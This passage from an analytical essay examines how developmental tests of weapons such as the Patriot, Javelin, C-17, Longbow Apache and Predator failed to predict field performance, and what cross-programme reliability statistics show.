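GAO gives the same total. A Scud moving at 3,750 miles an hour, or about 1,680 metres a second, travels about 575 metres in that time. GAO's table gives a shift of 687 metres, which implies a speed of about 2,000 metres a second. The discrepancy doesn't affect the outcome, because the Patriot would lose its target after about 20 hours, when the range gate had shifted by half its width.

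| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | GAO's estimate of the shift (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

This account doesn't explain why the clock error mattered. To predict where a Scud will be, the computer needs the time between two radar pulses, not the total time since it started. If both pulse times are wrong by 0.343 seconds, the error cancels when the computer subtracts one from the other.

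Skeel attributes the failure to a wartime software change. To help the Patriot cope with fast missiles, programmers had added a more accurate routine for converting clock time, but they did not insert it in all of the half dozen or so places where it was needed. The computer therefore subtracted an inaccurate time from an accurate one, and the error no longer cancelled out.

GAO blames the limited precision of the conversion and does not mention a partial correction. Skeel cites only "further inquiries" for his account, but it explains why an error in the total time mattered. If he is right, this error would have been harmless in the older software, and the Army made it dangerous by improving only part of the program.

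On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Army received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. Officials assumed that other users weren't running their batteries that long, but they corrected the software anyway and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. The new software arrived at Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

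A simple calculation from the Israeli data could have given crews a limit on how long to run the computer before restarting it. The shift grows in proportion to time, so 20 percent after eight hours means 50 percent after 20. Restarting took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the error to zero. The American units had little data of their own because their commanders feared that external recorders would shut the system down and decided not to use them.

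A developmental test that ran the wartime software for a day and then simulated a Scud would have found the fault, but the Army did an endurance test only after the attack. Testers who followed the original specification had no obvious reason to leave a Patriot running for days, and an operational test designed for its European mission could also have missed the problem. The Army needed to test the system again when its mission and software changed.

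### The Javelin and the C-17

The services had planned to put the Javelin and the C-17 into full production without the tests that revealed or confirmed each system's problem. Both cases come from the 1997 study of the test office.

The Army made more than 50 design changes to the Javelin, a portable anti-tank missile, after its initial operational test in 1993. The Army argued that passing technical tests was enough to show the modified missile was suitable for combat. GAO reported that the Army had not originally planned another operational test until 1998, more than a year after full-rate production was due to start.

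The test office insisted on an earlier test and required soldiers to carry the missiles a realistic distance before firing, in case handling affected their reliability. Some of those missiles then stayed in their tubes when the gunner pulled the trigger. The Army traced the fault to a badly designed harness of wires and restraining pins on the outside of the launch tube, and redesigned the harness.

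GAO does not say whether one of the 50 changes caused the fault or it had been there since 1993. Either way, the technical tests had not led the Army to fix it. Developmental testers could have found it by carrying a few missiles around before launching them, or perhaps by shaking them on a machine, but they would have had to suspect that carrying mattered. The Marten's contractor, for example, could run dozens of successful firings with missiles taken straight from the crate to the stand.

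Planning the test also revealed that the Army had no tactical doctrine specific to the Javelin, which no firing would have shown. The Army therefore had to work out how officers should use the Javelin with their other anti-tank weapons.

The Air Force wanted C-17s to be able to drop a brigade of paratroopers, which requires many aircraft to fly close together so that the soldiers land near one another. The Air Force said it did not need to test such a drop before full-rate production, but the test office insisted on one with part of a brigade and its equipment.

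The test confirmed that when C-17s flew in close formation, the turbulent air behind them could make the parachutes swing, partly deflate or collapse. Paratroopers could have been badly hurt or killed. In 1997 the Army had still not approved mass drops from this formation.

Drops from a single C-17 might not have revealed this problem, because there would have been no wake from other aircraft. Developmental testers could still have studied it by treating the formation, rather than the individual aircraft, as the test article. They could have used a few aircraft and dropped weighted dummies, which would have been safer than dropping people.

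### The Apache Longbow

The AH-64D Longbow Apache, an attack helicopter, did very well in most of its operational test. The test office had insisted that the Army test a company of older AH-64A Apaches alongside it. GAO reported that testers credited the new helicopter with 300 "instances of lethality" and the old one with 75, and judged the new one about eight times more survivable. They recorded 34 cases in which the older helicopters fired on friendly forces, and none for the new ones.

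The Army planned to buy some AH-64D helicopters with a fire-control radar and some without. The test office made sure the mock battles included a demanding enemy air defence network with a specific threat it considered important. The radar-equipped helicopters could not suppress those defences enough for the others to reach their battle positions without a significant chance of being engaged. The test therefore raised the question of how many of each variant the Army should buy.

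Conventional developmental testing probably would not have answered that question. The problem depended on the enemy's defences and on the Army's plan to send the two variants into battle together, and nothing on either helicopter had broken. Engineers might have suspected the problem from a simulation, but only if it included a capable enemy and a realistic plan of attack.

### The Next Generation Jammer

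The Next Generation Jammer Mid-Band is a pair of pods that hang under the wings of the Navy's EA-18G Growler aircraft and jam enemy radars and communications. The Navy authorised low-rate production in June 2021. In April 2023 it certified the jammer as ready for its initial operational test, which it finished in December 2024.

The test office concluded that, against the threats in the open-air tests, the jammer was at least as effective as the system it will replace. But it judged the jammer unsuitable for operational missions because its reliability and availability still needed to improve, according to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). The jammer met its maintenance requirements, and the crews found their training adequate. By the time of the report, the Navy had sent it to five squadrons.

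This case is less clear than the others because the detailed results are classified and the report does not give the developmental results. It calls the reliability concerns "lingering", which suggests that the Navy knew about at least some of them before the operational test. Engineers may have measured the problem accurately, in which case officials accepted a known weakness, and better developmental testing would not have changed that.

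Reliability also takes a long time to measure. Suppose a jamming pod is meant to average 100 hours between failures (an invented figure), and failures occur at random. To be 95 percent confident that it meets the target, testers need about 300 hours of operation without a failure. If the pod fails once, they need about 470 hours in total. Ten successful two-hour flights are good evidence that the pod works, but they add up to only 20 hours, which is very little evidence about how often it will fail.

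The operational test was also limited, because the ranges could not reproduce a complex enough electromagnetic environment or the most advanced enemy systems. The jammer might therefore do worse against a sophisticated enemy than it did on the range. To help address these limits, the test office supplemented the flights with modelling and simulation.

The same year's report included a similar finding about a heat-seeking sensor for the Navy's F/A-18 fighters. According to FlightGlobal, the sensor detected realistic targets at useful ranges, but operational testing revealed problems that limited its effectiveness in air combat, where pilots need a sensor to do more than detect targets.

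### How field conditions expose faults

Seven mechanisms account for most of what went wrong in these cases.

| Mechanism | Why a developmental test can miss it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Faults at interfaces | A part works in its own test, but a new system changes the conditions around it | The contact exploder worked at 33.5 knots but failed at 46.3 |
| One fault masking another | The weapon fails before it reaches the point where the next fault would appear | Deep-running torpedoes often passed under hulls without testing the contact exploder |
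| Handling by ordinary users | Specialists may treat the test article more gently, or prepare it differently | Javelins stuck in their tubes after soldiers had carried them |
| Long running times | Short trials and frequent restarts keep small errors small | The Patriot lost its target after about 20 hours |
| Group use | Testers often examine one article at a time | C-17 wakes threatened parachutes during formation drops |
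| An opponent who adapts | Targets and simulators usually do what the testers planned | Air defences threatened Apaches without the fire-control radar |
| Design changes after testing | The earlier results describe a different version | Programmers updated only part of the Patriot's time conversion |

Several mechanisms can combine in one failure. If Skeel's account is right, a partial change to the Patriot's software created a mismatch between two calculations, and a long running time made the mismatch large enough to cause the failure. The new routine would have passed a test on its own, and the whole system would have passed a one-hour test. To find the fault, testers needed to run the new version for a long time and then give it a fast target.

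Faults at interfaces are a particular problem for software, because programmers can change one part without touching the others that depend on it. In the early 1990s, GAO's *Software Challenges in Mission-Critical DOD Systems* found that the testing of defence software was often flawed. Some programmes had tested against inaccurate models, and some had left out system-level integration testing.

Design changes are hard to avoid, since developmental testing is partly meant to decide what to change. But after enough changes, the test results may no longer apply to the weapon in use. For example, the Navy declared one configuration of its MQ-4C Triton, a large surveillance drone, ready for use in July 2023 and has since fielded five other configurations. DOT&E reported in March 2026 that the Navy had not operationally tested any of the five for effectiveness or suitability.

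Problems with the Triton's equipment for intercepting signals prevented realistic trials, so its initial operational test had not started. The later versions may be better than the 2023 version, but according to the test office, nobody knows how the changes affected the drone's effectiveness, even on the imaging missions for which there were some earlier results.

Of the seven mechanisms, an adapting opponent is the hardest to test for. The Apache's mock enemy was more demanding than the Army had planned, but the testers had still chosen it. For the Air Force's sensor-fuzed weapon, the test office insisted on a second phase of operational testing with additional countermeasures. That reduced uncertainty about the weapon's performance, but a real enemy could invent countermeasures that the testers hadn't thought of.

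### Was the developmental testing simply bad?

A critic could say that these cases call for better developmental testing rather than a separate operational test. A fishing net and a steel plate were enough to expose two of the Mark 14's faults, so the Navy's engineers should have used them before the war. An endurance run could have exposed the Patriot's fault, and testers could have found the Javelin's by carrying it on a walk before firing it.

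The critic is largely right about the Mark 14. The Japanese navy tested its torpedoes extensively with live fire against target ships, and Cox describes them as reliable. German torpedoes had almost the same combination of faults as the American ones, including an unsatisfactory and untested magnetic exploder, according to the Naval Submarine League history. Japanese torpedoes also had a simpler design, so more testing may not be the only reason they were reliable, but the comparison suggests that the American failures were avoidable.

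The objection is weaker for the other cases. The engineers had to choose their tests before anyone had found the fault, when the right test was harder to identify. Suppose ten conditions might affect the Marten, such as cold, smoke, rough handling and the time since the sight was switched on, and each has only two settings. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, and the Army has 60 missiles for developmental firings. Good statistical design lets testers estimate the effect of each condition without trying every combination, but it doesn't help with a condition nobody listed.

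Operational testing can include such conditions without anyone listing them. Soldiers who spend two weeks with a missile will carry it, drop it, sit on it and leave it in the rain. The test still covers only a small sample of possible conditions, but that sample is closer to ordinary use than a longer engineering checklist would be. This advantage depends on the test resembling the way troops will eventually use the weapon. The Patriot's use in the Gulf, for example, did not resemble its original mission.

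Some problems are also hard to describe as a failure to meet a technical specification. For example, how many Apaches should carry a radar depended on tactics, numbers and the enemy. Engineers could add all of these to a developmental test, along with typical crews and a realistic mission, but it would then be very close to an operational test.

The services had the means to run the disputed tests on the Javelin and the C-17 but did not think they were worth running before production. Better engineering methods would therefore not have settled those disputes either.

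Good developmental testing and good operational testing also support each other. Once Lockwood's submarine crews had found that the contact exploder failed in combat, engineers knew which bench test to run. By dropping warheads onto a plate, they could reproduce the fault, find its cause much more cheaply than by firing at Japanese ships, and then check the repair.

### Are famous failures a fair sample?

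These six cases were easy to find because something went wrong. A weapon that passed its developmental tests and then worked as expected is less likely to get a government investigation or an article about a scandal. The examples of the test office's successes are also a selected group, since GAO chose its 13 programmes from those the office had already affected.

The cases therefore do not show how often a good developmental result is misleading. If 200 weapons passed their developmental tests, an author could find six striking failures whether ten of them later failed or 100 did. Estimating the rate would require a set of programmes chosen without regard to their results, with both the developmental and the operational outcome for each.

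This matters when deciding whether to pay for a test. In the earlier example, a winter test of the Marten was worth its cost if the chance of a serious cold-weather fault was above one in six. The Javelin's faulty harness is almost no help in judging whether the Marten's chance is one in 20 or one in three.

The selection can also hide failures. A weapon with a serious fault may never go to war, or its results may be classified. In early 1942, a list of the Mark 14's known defects would have been short, because the Bureau was blaming many of the failures on the captains who fired it. Dramatic faults with simple explanations are also easier to remember than a pod that breaks down somewhat too often. The famous cases may therefore exaggerate how often weapons fail in surprising ways and understate how often they are merely unreliable.

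The cases can still show that a type of failure is possible, since this takes only one example. Each of these failures also has a physical or tactical explanation that could apply to other systems. A tester who knows about the Patriot failure has a reason to run the next system for several days, even without knowing how many systems have a similar fault. The extra test may cost little, and the tester can decide how much more to spend after seeing the result.

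## Have fielded systems done more than their tests showed?

A list of famous failures leaves out any weapon that did better than its testers expected. Such weapons exist, but a weapon can look better in the field than in its tests for several reasons, and the Marten could illustrate four of them. Suppose that in its tests, soldiers hit 85 percent of the tanks they fired at.

- **A combination does more than its parts suggested.** A platoon pairs the Marten with a small drone that watches the far side of a hill. The soldiers now know where each tank will appear, and they stop twice as many.
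- **Soldiers put the system to a new use.** The Marten's sight turns out to be good at spotting people in the dark, so the platoon uses it to guard its camp. Nobody tested it for that.
- **The field task is easier than the test.** The war takes place in warm, clear weather against old tanks that make no smoke, and the soldiers hit 19 out of 20. The missile is no better than it was.
- **Somebody counts wrongly.** The platoon reports 19 destroyed tanks, and a survey after the war finds that eight of them were decoys.

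A fielded weapon can do more than its tests showed because the Army uses it in a new combination or for a new purpose, which gives the Army an ability it lacked before. An easy war or an inaccurate count can also raise the weapon's measured performance without adding any ability. Real cases tend to mix these explanations.

### The Longbow crews who fired from cover

The best-documented gain comes from the Longbow Apache's operational test in early 1995. GAO reported that the new helicopters scored 300 "instances of lethality" and the old ones 75. Had the old helicopters not flown too, nobody could have told whether the 300 reflected a good helicopter or a weak enemy.

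The test had two main phases, according to DOT&E's *AH-64D Longbow Apache*, an entry in its annual report for fiscal 1997. In January and February, crews fired at targets on a range at China Lake, California, and the new helicopters could engage obscured targets that the old ones couldn't find. In March, both companies flew missions against a battalion-sized enemy with strong air defences. A scoring system removed casualties from the battle as they happened, so a helicopter counted as shot down could not be credited with further kills.

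The test office also insisted that the new helicopters improve on the old ones by 20 percent, a standard the master plan had not formally included. Testers had to count targets killed and helicopters lost. Four times as many instances of lethality is far above the 20 percent standard.

Crews also used an unexpected tactic in the mock battles. The helicopter normally chose each missile's firing mode automatically, but crews often overrode it. They located a target, dropped behind cover and launched from there before the missile had locked on. DOT&E's *Longbow Hellfire*, from the following year's report, calls this a "powerful technique" that made the helicopters much more likely to survive.

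The crews used it in more than half of their engagements. But the Army's tactics for the helicopter did not include it, developmental testers had hardly tried it, and the Army's test report did not mention it. The test office found it by reanalysing the data. Of the cases here, this comes closest to a combination doing more than its parts suggested. The helicopter and the missile already had specifications, but only crews with a strong reason to hide discovered what the two could do together.

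Nobody knew how often these missiles would hit, because no tester had fired a live one in this way. The 300 may include shots that would have missed. As a rough check, suppose 60 percent of the 300 came from covered positions and all of those missiles would have missed. The new helicopters would still have 120 instances to the old ones' 75. The eightfold gain in survivability is less certain, because crews who could not hit anything from behind a hill would have had to leave cover.

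The test office and the Army then planned a follow-on test. They first used computer simulations to vary the range to the target, its speed and direction, and the delay between finding it and firing. The delay matters because a tank moving at 36 kilometres an hour travels 100 metres in ten seconds. They used the results to choose a few informative cases for live firings at moving vehicles, in which the Army planned to use only eight to ten missiles. The test was unfinished when the office wrote its fiscal 1998 report, but the early results had not changed the office's view that the Longbow was effective.

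Most of the new helicopters would have the weakness that the mock battles exposed in those without radar, because the Army planned to fit the radar to only 227 of 758. A company would have three helicopters with radar and five without.

Testers can use a baseline for a single piece of equipment too. The test office insisted that the Navy test whether a jammer called the ASPJ helped the F-14D fighter survive, as well as its compatibility with the aircraft's electronics. This took 18 more flights. The Navy concluded that the jammer worked against the type of missile that shot down an F-16 over Bosnia in 1995, but the testing also confirmed doubts about the jammer's reliability.

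### The Predator gets a missile

The Predator drone appears to have proved its testers wrong. The test office reported in 2001 that it was "not operationally effective or suitable", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Little Predator That Could*. Yet the Air Force had already deployed it in combat several times, and American forces were soon using it in Afghanistan, where it fired missiles as well as taking pictures.

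The testers had evaluated the Predator for a different job. DOT&E's *RQ-1A Predator Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV) System*, from fiscal 1998, gives the drone's mission as reconnaissance, surveillance and targeting. Its cameras could produce poor images from 25,000 feet, so crews sometimes had to descend to perhaps 10,000 feet, where a slow aircraft is easy to shoot. The Pentagon acknowledged losing about 20 Predators since the programme began, and an Air Force official said that most went down over enemy territory.

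Arming the Predator didn't fix these problems. It gave the drone a new use by adding the Hellfire, a missile that Army helicopters already carried. Before demonstrating the combination, the government had to check that an armed drone complied with an arms control treaty. A Pentagon briefing posted by the Federation of American Scientists said that the recent demonstration had shown the armed Predator to be capable of combat. A reconnaissance test could not have measured how well the drone would attack. The demonstration showed that it could attack, but not how often it would succeed.

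The crews also made the old job easier. According to AccessWDUN, a local news site in Georgia, the test office found that users had learned to work around many of the drone's known faults, for example by flying it only in perfect weather. Avoiding bad weather can raise the success rate without improving the drone. Suppose a drone completes 90 percent of its missions in clear weather and 20 percent in bad weather. A test with equal numbers of flights in each would produce a 55 percent success rate, while a unit that flies only on clear days would report 90 percent. A commander who needs pictures during a storm should plan for a 20 percent success rate.

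The crews were skilled at judging when to fly, and a fair account of the drone in use should include that skill. But the director, Thomas Christie, wrote that the Predator could not become effective and suitable until the Air Force addressed its shortfalls.

The Air Force's own testers disagreed with him. Inside Defense reported that they considered the programme troubled but still effective and suitable enough for military use. It also noted that the test office had relied on tests from before the Afghan deployment.

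The dispute is partly about what to compare the drone with. A Predator that misses its requirements may still be much better than no drone. Christie accepted this kind of reasoning in general, writing in DOT&E's *Annual Report FY2001* (2002) that his office was looking for systems it could help to field faster because they would already add to what American forces could do. So while the Predator's later service is good evidence that an unsuitable weapon can be useful, it is poor evidence that the testers had misjudged it.

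### Joint STARS over Bosnia

In the 1990s the Air Force sent Joint STARS, an aircraft with a radar for watching vehicles on the ground, to support the peacekeeping operation in Bosnia. The deployment came before the full-rate production decision and replaced a planned part of the operational test at the Army's National Training Center in California.

The Air Force's testers gave Joint STARS a positive assessment, "suitable with deficiencies", but the test office called the aircraft unsuitable as tested. The office said that Joint STARS had met the standard on one of the three main questions about its effectiveness, with limitations, and that the evidence could not settle the other two. The aircraft had met 18 of 71 performance criteria. The other 53 needed more testing, so they should not all count as failures.

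A real peacekeeping operation offers few chances to do some of the tasks a weapon was built for. Joint STARS was meant to help with targeting and battle management as well as surveillance, but a crew monitoring a ceasefire directs few attacks. The testers could have learned more about those two tasks from a mock war in California.

The Air Force and the test office also disagreed about how to describe an empty radar screen. When hills blocked the radar's view, the Air Force wrote that there was "nothing significant to report". The test office objected that the crew could not see anything. The Air Force's wording might lead a reader to think that the radar had searched the valley and found it empty.

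### The Patriot's shrinking success rate

During the 1991 Gulf War, the Patriot appeared to be the best example of a system doing more than its tests had shown. When Iraq invaded Kuwait, the missile could not engage Iraq's extended-range Scuds, which flew faster than the Soviet missiles it had been adapted to stop. Davis (1992) testified on behalf of GAO in *Operation Desert Storm* that the Army and its contractor modified the software in less than a week. The Army had only three of the newest Patriot missiles in August 1990, and about 600 in the Gulf region by the end of January 1991.

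The Army described its engineering tests of the Patriot against missile targets as completely successful, according to the Congressional Research Service report *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness* (Hildreth, 1992). The Gulf War then seemed to confirm those results. In a speech to workers at the Patriot plant, President Bush mocked critics who had doubted that test-range results would hold up in battle (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library).

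The official figures then fell for more than a year. The House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile System* (1992) records most of the decline, and GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) gives the last figures in the table.

| When | Who | Claim or finding |
|---|---|---|
| February 1991 | President Bush | Patriots intercepted 41 of the 42 Scuds they engaged |
| After the war | Testimony to Congress | 96 percent success |
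| February 1992 | The Army's Patriot project manager | About 70 percent success: over 80 percent in Saudi Arabia and over 50 percent in Israel |
| April 1992 | The Army, after a new analysis | High confidence that Patriots destroyed 25 percent of the warheads they targeted |
| September 1992 | GAO | Strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in about 9 percent of cases, and weaker evidence in another 16 percent |

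Part of the fall comes from changing definitions of success. Bush counted interceptions. The project manager counted a success if a Patriot destroyed or disabled a Scud's warhead, or pushed it off course so that it landed outside the protected area. The later figures include only warheads that Patriots destroyed or disabled.

GAO's summary is also unclear about the base for its percentages. It refers to Patriot launches in one place and to engagements that the Army had counted as kills in another. The 9 and 16 percent figures add up to 25 percent, the share in which the Army had high confidence, so GAO probably divided that group into cases with stronger and weaker evidence. The Christian Science Monitor's *New US House Committee Report Will Say Patriot Missile Failed* puts the number of engagements at 47. On that count, the evidence was strong for about four Scuds and weaker for seven or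 eight more.

The original claims were wrong partly because the Patriot's computer recorded a "probable kill" when the missile exploded near the point where it had calculated the target to be. Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist who became the Patriot's main critic, explained to the committee that the missile's fragments spread over an area that grows with the square of the distance, so a miss of 30 metres is one-ninth as likely to do damage as a miss of 10 metres.

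According to the Army, a Patriot's fuse could detonate the missile at up to six times the distance required for a likely kill, and the computer would still record a probable kill. By Postol's rule, such a shot would be 36 times less likely to do damage. Sometimes there was no warhead at the chosen point, because the Scuds broke up as they fell. The committee found that at least 45 percent of the 158 Patriots fired in the war were fired at debris or false targets.

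The Army's other main evidence was that many Scuds had done no damage. Its laboratory assumed that a Patriot had destroyed the warhead unless somebody found damage, although some units had not looked for any. One engineer surveyed the damage in Saudi Arabia in 24 days, often inspecting sites after people had filled the craters and removed the debris. A photograph labelled as a disabled Scud warhead actually showed a fuel tank. A second source was a spreadsheet that an Army air-defence manager had compiled from telephone calls. It included cases in which Patriot operators claimed to have destroyed more warheads than the number of missiles Iraq had fired.

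The Army had repeated the Apache missions with older helicopters, but nobody could repeat the Scud attacks without Patriots. Some Scuds did arrive without a Patriot being fired at them, and these provide a crude baseline. The committee found that some of them also broke up in flight, and that their warheads were duds or burned only partly. On 14 February 1991, for example, two Scuds broke up over northern Saudi Arabia with no Patriot involved. If a Patriot had exploded nearby, the Army might have counted them as kills.

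The people who made the assessment also had a stake in the result. They were nine officials from the Patriot programme office and related Army offices, and staff from Raytheon, the missile's manufacturer. By April 1992 the Army had paid Raytheon $520,000 for its part of the analysis.

The critics' evidence had weaknesses too. Postol relied on television footage, in which most Patriots seemed to miss by hundreds of metres. Peter Zimmerman, a physicist who defended the Patriot, replied that a Scud travels about 35 metres between two frames of video, so a hit could look like a late explosion behind the target. That effect is too small to explain a gap of several hundred metres. But experts told GAO (1992) that the footage had poor image quality, did not show depth, and was not a reliable way to count hits.

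Charles Zraket, a former president of the research organisation MITRE, argued from the damage instead. He said something must have prevented a catastrophe, because a Scud warhead could demolish most houses and more than 30 Scuds had fallen in inhabited areas of each country. This is a fair point about the warheads that fell in cities, although duds could explain some of those cases, but it is much weaker for the many that landed in the desert or the sea.

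GAO concluded that nobody could say precisely how well the Patriot had done, because the Army had not collected the data. The 9 percent is the share of cases with good evidence of success, so the true rate could be higher. But if the true rate were near 98 percent, there would probably be better evidence of success. The clock error at Dhahran cannot explain the gap between the two figures, because that battery never engaged the Scud.

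Other weapons besides the Patriot also had inflated reputations. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), a review of the air campaign, found that many claims about the F-117 stealth aircraft, the Tomahawk missile and laser-guided bombs were overstated, misleading, inconsistent with the data or impossible to verify.

### A bomb that did what it was supposed to do

In June 2025 the Air Force dropped 14 GBU-57 bombs on underground nuclear sites in Iran. Each bomb weighs 30,000 pounds and carries sensors that detect how deep it has gone, so that it explodes at a chosen depth. This was the first publicly reported use of the GBU-57 in combat.

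The test office reported that the bombs "met release parameters, guided accurately to their aimpoints, and functioned as intended". It then took the weapon off its oversight list, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Testing Shows Progress on Key Air Force Missiles and Bombs*. On this account, the field result matched expectations.

The finding shows that the bombs worked, but not how much damage they did to the sites, which also depends on the rock, the depth of the tunnels and the quality of the intelligence. Fourteen successes in 14 attempts give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 77 to 100 percent for the bomb's reliability. Even that interval assumes 14 independent trials, but bombs dropped in one operation share much of their planning and many conditions.

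### Why good surprises leave a thin record

Investigators worked out the clock error in the Patriot's failure at Dhahran to a fraction of a second, but the weapon's successes in the same war left so little evidence that GAO could not count them. A failure gives investigators a reason to start work and often some wreckage to examine, whereas the evidence of a successful interception is an absence of damage, which could have many other causes.

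Testers add to the imbalance by asking whether a weapon meets its requirements. A requirement sets a minimum, and test reports describe any failure to meet it. If the weapon does something useful that nobody required, the test plan may have no place to record it. Christie wanted his office to report what each system had shown it could do, as well as whether it met its requirements.

Many gains also appear only after formal testing ends. By then, no company is flying the same missions in the older aircraft for comparison, and a crew that discovers a useful technique has more reason to teach it to the next crew than to write it up. If the technique works against a real enemy, the Army also has reason to keep it secret.

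The people most eager to publicise a weapon's success often built it, bought it or commanded the troops who used it. The public record may therefore contain too many claims that weapons outperformed their tests, and too few measurements to check them against. A small number of confirmed cases is weak evidence that such cases are rare. This matters when someone argues that an AI system is safe because it can't do something dangerous.

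Testers can improve the record with fairly little effort. In the Longbow's case, they already had a baseline, a count of kills and losses, and data on how the crews had fired. The Army had access to the same data as the test office but left the crews' most common firing technique out of its report.

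## How well do developmental results predict operational ones?

Weapons are usually less reliable in operational tests than in developmental ones, often by a factor of two or more. Counts across many programmes are better evidence of this than famous failures, but most of these counts include only operational results.

### The record across programmes

The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) gathers many of these counts. The council, part of the National Academies, wrote it at the Pentagon's request because weapons kept missing their reliability requirements. The first four rows of the table come from that study, and the last two come from DOT&E's annual report for fiscal 2025.

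| Period | Group counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1985–1990 | Operational tests of the most expensive class of programme | 41% met their reliability requirements |
| 1996–2000 | The same class | 20% met them |
| 1997–2006 | Operational tests of major Army systems | One third met them |
| 2006–2011 | 52 systems on which the test office reported to Congress | 50% met their reliability thresholds, and 30% were unsuitable |
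| Fiscal 2016–2024 | Systems that the test office could assess | 53% effective (89 of 167) and 48% suitable (77 of 159) |
| Fiscal 2025 | Systems that the test office could assess | 36% effective (4 of 11) and 23% suitable (3 of 13) |

Thomas Christie, the test office's director in the early 2000s, wrote that 80 percent of the Army systems that had recently reached operational testing failed to achieve even half of their required reliability (quoted in the National Research Council's *Testing of Defense Systems in an Evolutionary Acquisition Environment*, 2006).

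The council's 2015 study also reports that only 30 percent of 170 systems since 1985 had failed to demonstrate their reliability requirements, which is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's estimate that most operational tests missed them. One possible reason is that a weapon may fail one test and pass the next, so a count of tests would include a failure that a count of weapons might leave out. Missing a reliability threshold is also different from being unsuitable, as the 52 systems show.

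The latest figures cover very few systems, so the apparent steep decline may be due to chance. Four of 11 systems were rated effective, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 11 to 69 percent. Three of 13 were rated suitable, which gives an interval of about 5 to 54 percent. Both intervals include the averages for the previous nine years. The office also rated four systems partially effective and two partially suitable, and it lacked the data for a full assessment in 10 of its 28 evaluation reports. Earlier annual figures also varied widely. In fiscal 2011, 9 of 15 systems (60 percent) missed their reliability thresholds, compared with between 25 and 46 percent in the preceding years.

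About half of major weapons have recently proved suitable, and about half effective. Developmental tests can still predict operational results better than chance, because the published counts leave out the designs rejected earlier. Suppose engineers test 100 designs, of which 30 would work well in the field. They reject 40 bad ones and send the other 60 to operational testing, where 30 succeed. Half of those 60 fail, but the developmental tests raised the chance that a design would work from 30 to 50 percent.

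The counts also combine cases where developmental tests missed a problem with cases where they revealed it but officials went ahead anyway. The National Research Council found in 2015 that poor reliability in operational tests could generally be traced to shortfalls in the earliest stages of developmental testing. In those programmes, the early results may have been a fairly good warning, but officials had little reason to act on it, since all 52 systems went into full-rate production, including the half that had missed their thresholds.

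In its 2008 report on developmental testing, the Defense Science Board looked for the cause and concluded that over the previous 15 years the Defense Department had largely stopped practising "reliability growth", in which engineers find failures, repair them and check that the weapon lasts longer. Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's acting head of acquisition, told a National Research Council workshop that the problem became very serious in the mid-1990s, when reforms eliminated military standards and cut staff.

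That timing fits the fall from 41 to 20 percent. But weapons also came to depend more on software and on connections among dozens of subsystems, so we can't tell from the counts how much of the decline the reforms caused. The board wanted programmes to design for reliability from the start, and warned that no amount of testing would make up for failing to do so.

### How large is the gap?

According to a 2006 National Research Council study, the average time to a weapon's first failure is typically two to four times shorter in operational testing than in developmental testing. A radio that averages 100 hours before its first failure on an engineer's bench would average perhaps 25 to 50 hours with soldiers. The council presents this as the experience of people who buy and test weapons, so it is closer to a rule of thumb than a measurement.

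The gap seems smaller for vehicles. According to *Statistical Methods for Combining Information*, reliability in a typical vehicle programme falls by 20 to 50 percent in operational testing. A 50 percent fall means that the vehicle breaks down twice as often, which is the bottom of the council's range.

Reliability can fall between developmental and operational testing, even though engineers repair the faults they find, because rough roads, inexperienced drivers and unfamiliar missions can cause more failures than the repairs prevent. Some statisticians have assumed that reliability would rise. The incentives described earlier widen the gap between developmental and operational results. According to the 2006 study, programmes with early failures risk losing funding to programmes that seem to have none, so contractors and officials choose test conditions in which a weapon will do well.

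Part of the gap may come from how people count failures. The National Research Council's *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998) describes "scoring conferences", where six to eight testers, evaluators and representatives of the programme manager decide which possible failures count. Excusing the dropped Marten launcher, for example, would lower the official failure rate. Anyone comparing two failure rates needs to check that the same kinds of event count in both.

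A small error in predicting reliability can be expensive. A former director of the test office calculated that the Navy would have saved $592.3 million over 20 years if one type of Seahawk helicopter had run an average of 2.4 hours longer before failing.

Testers could make developmental results more predictive by testing at what the 2006 study calls the "edge of the envelope", conditions so hard that a weapon can barely succeed. If the Marten's engineers have data from both mild and severe cold, they can estimate its performance on a moderately cold night by interpolating, whereas with data only from mild days they have to guess how far the trend continues. The study also recommended making developmental test conditions more like real use, even in tests of a single component.

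### Why good parts can make a bad weapon

Engineers often have much more data on a weapon's parts than on the complete weapon. If all the parts have to work, and their failures are independent, the chance that the weapon works is the product of the chances for the parts:

R = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If a weapon needs all ten of its parts to work, and each independently works 99 percent of the time, the weapon works 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4 percent, of the time. So even on favourable assumptions, it fails almost one time in ten.

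The formula also leaves out the connections between the parts. Suppose the Marten has ten such parts, but the seeker's signal fails to reach the steering fins in one launch out of ten, and nobody has tested for this. The missile's reliability is then 0.904 × 0.9, or about 81 percent. Testing the seeker and the fins separately would never reveal the problem. The council's 2015 study recommended that designers look specifically for failures caused by interactions among hardware, software and people.

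Assuming that parts fail independently can make the estimate too low or too high. If the ten parts all fail in the same 1 percent of launches, perhaps because of extreme cold, the other 99 percent of launches succeed, so the product is too low. With backup parts, the estimate can be too high. Two seekers that each work 90 percent of the time would give a 99 percent chance that at least one works if their failures were independent, but only a 90 percent chance if they always fail together, perhaps because smoke blinds both.

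The reliability figures for the parts may also be wrong. If vibration inside the missile reduces each part's reliability from 99 to 97 percent, the calculated reliability of the whole missile falls from 90 to 74 percent. For electronics, the Pentagon and its contractors long relied on MIL-HDBK-217, a handbook of predicted failure rates. The National Research Council called the handbook and its successors invalid and inaccurate, and wanted engineers to study the physical causes of failure instead.

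Multiplying the parts' reliabilities is still worth doing because it gives testers a figure to compare with the complete weapon's reliability. If the calculation gives 90 percent but only 81 percent of whole-missile firings succeed, engineers have a reason to look at the connections between the parts. But they shouldn't use the calculated figure as a substitute for firing the missile.

### Why adding the data together misleads

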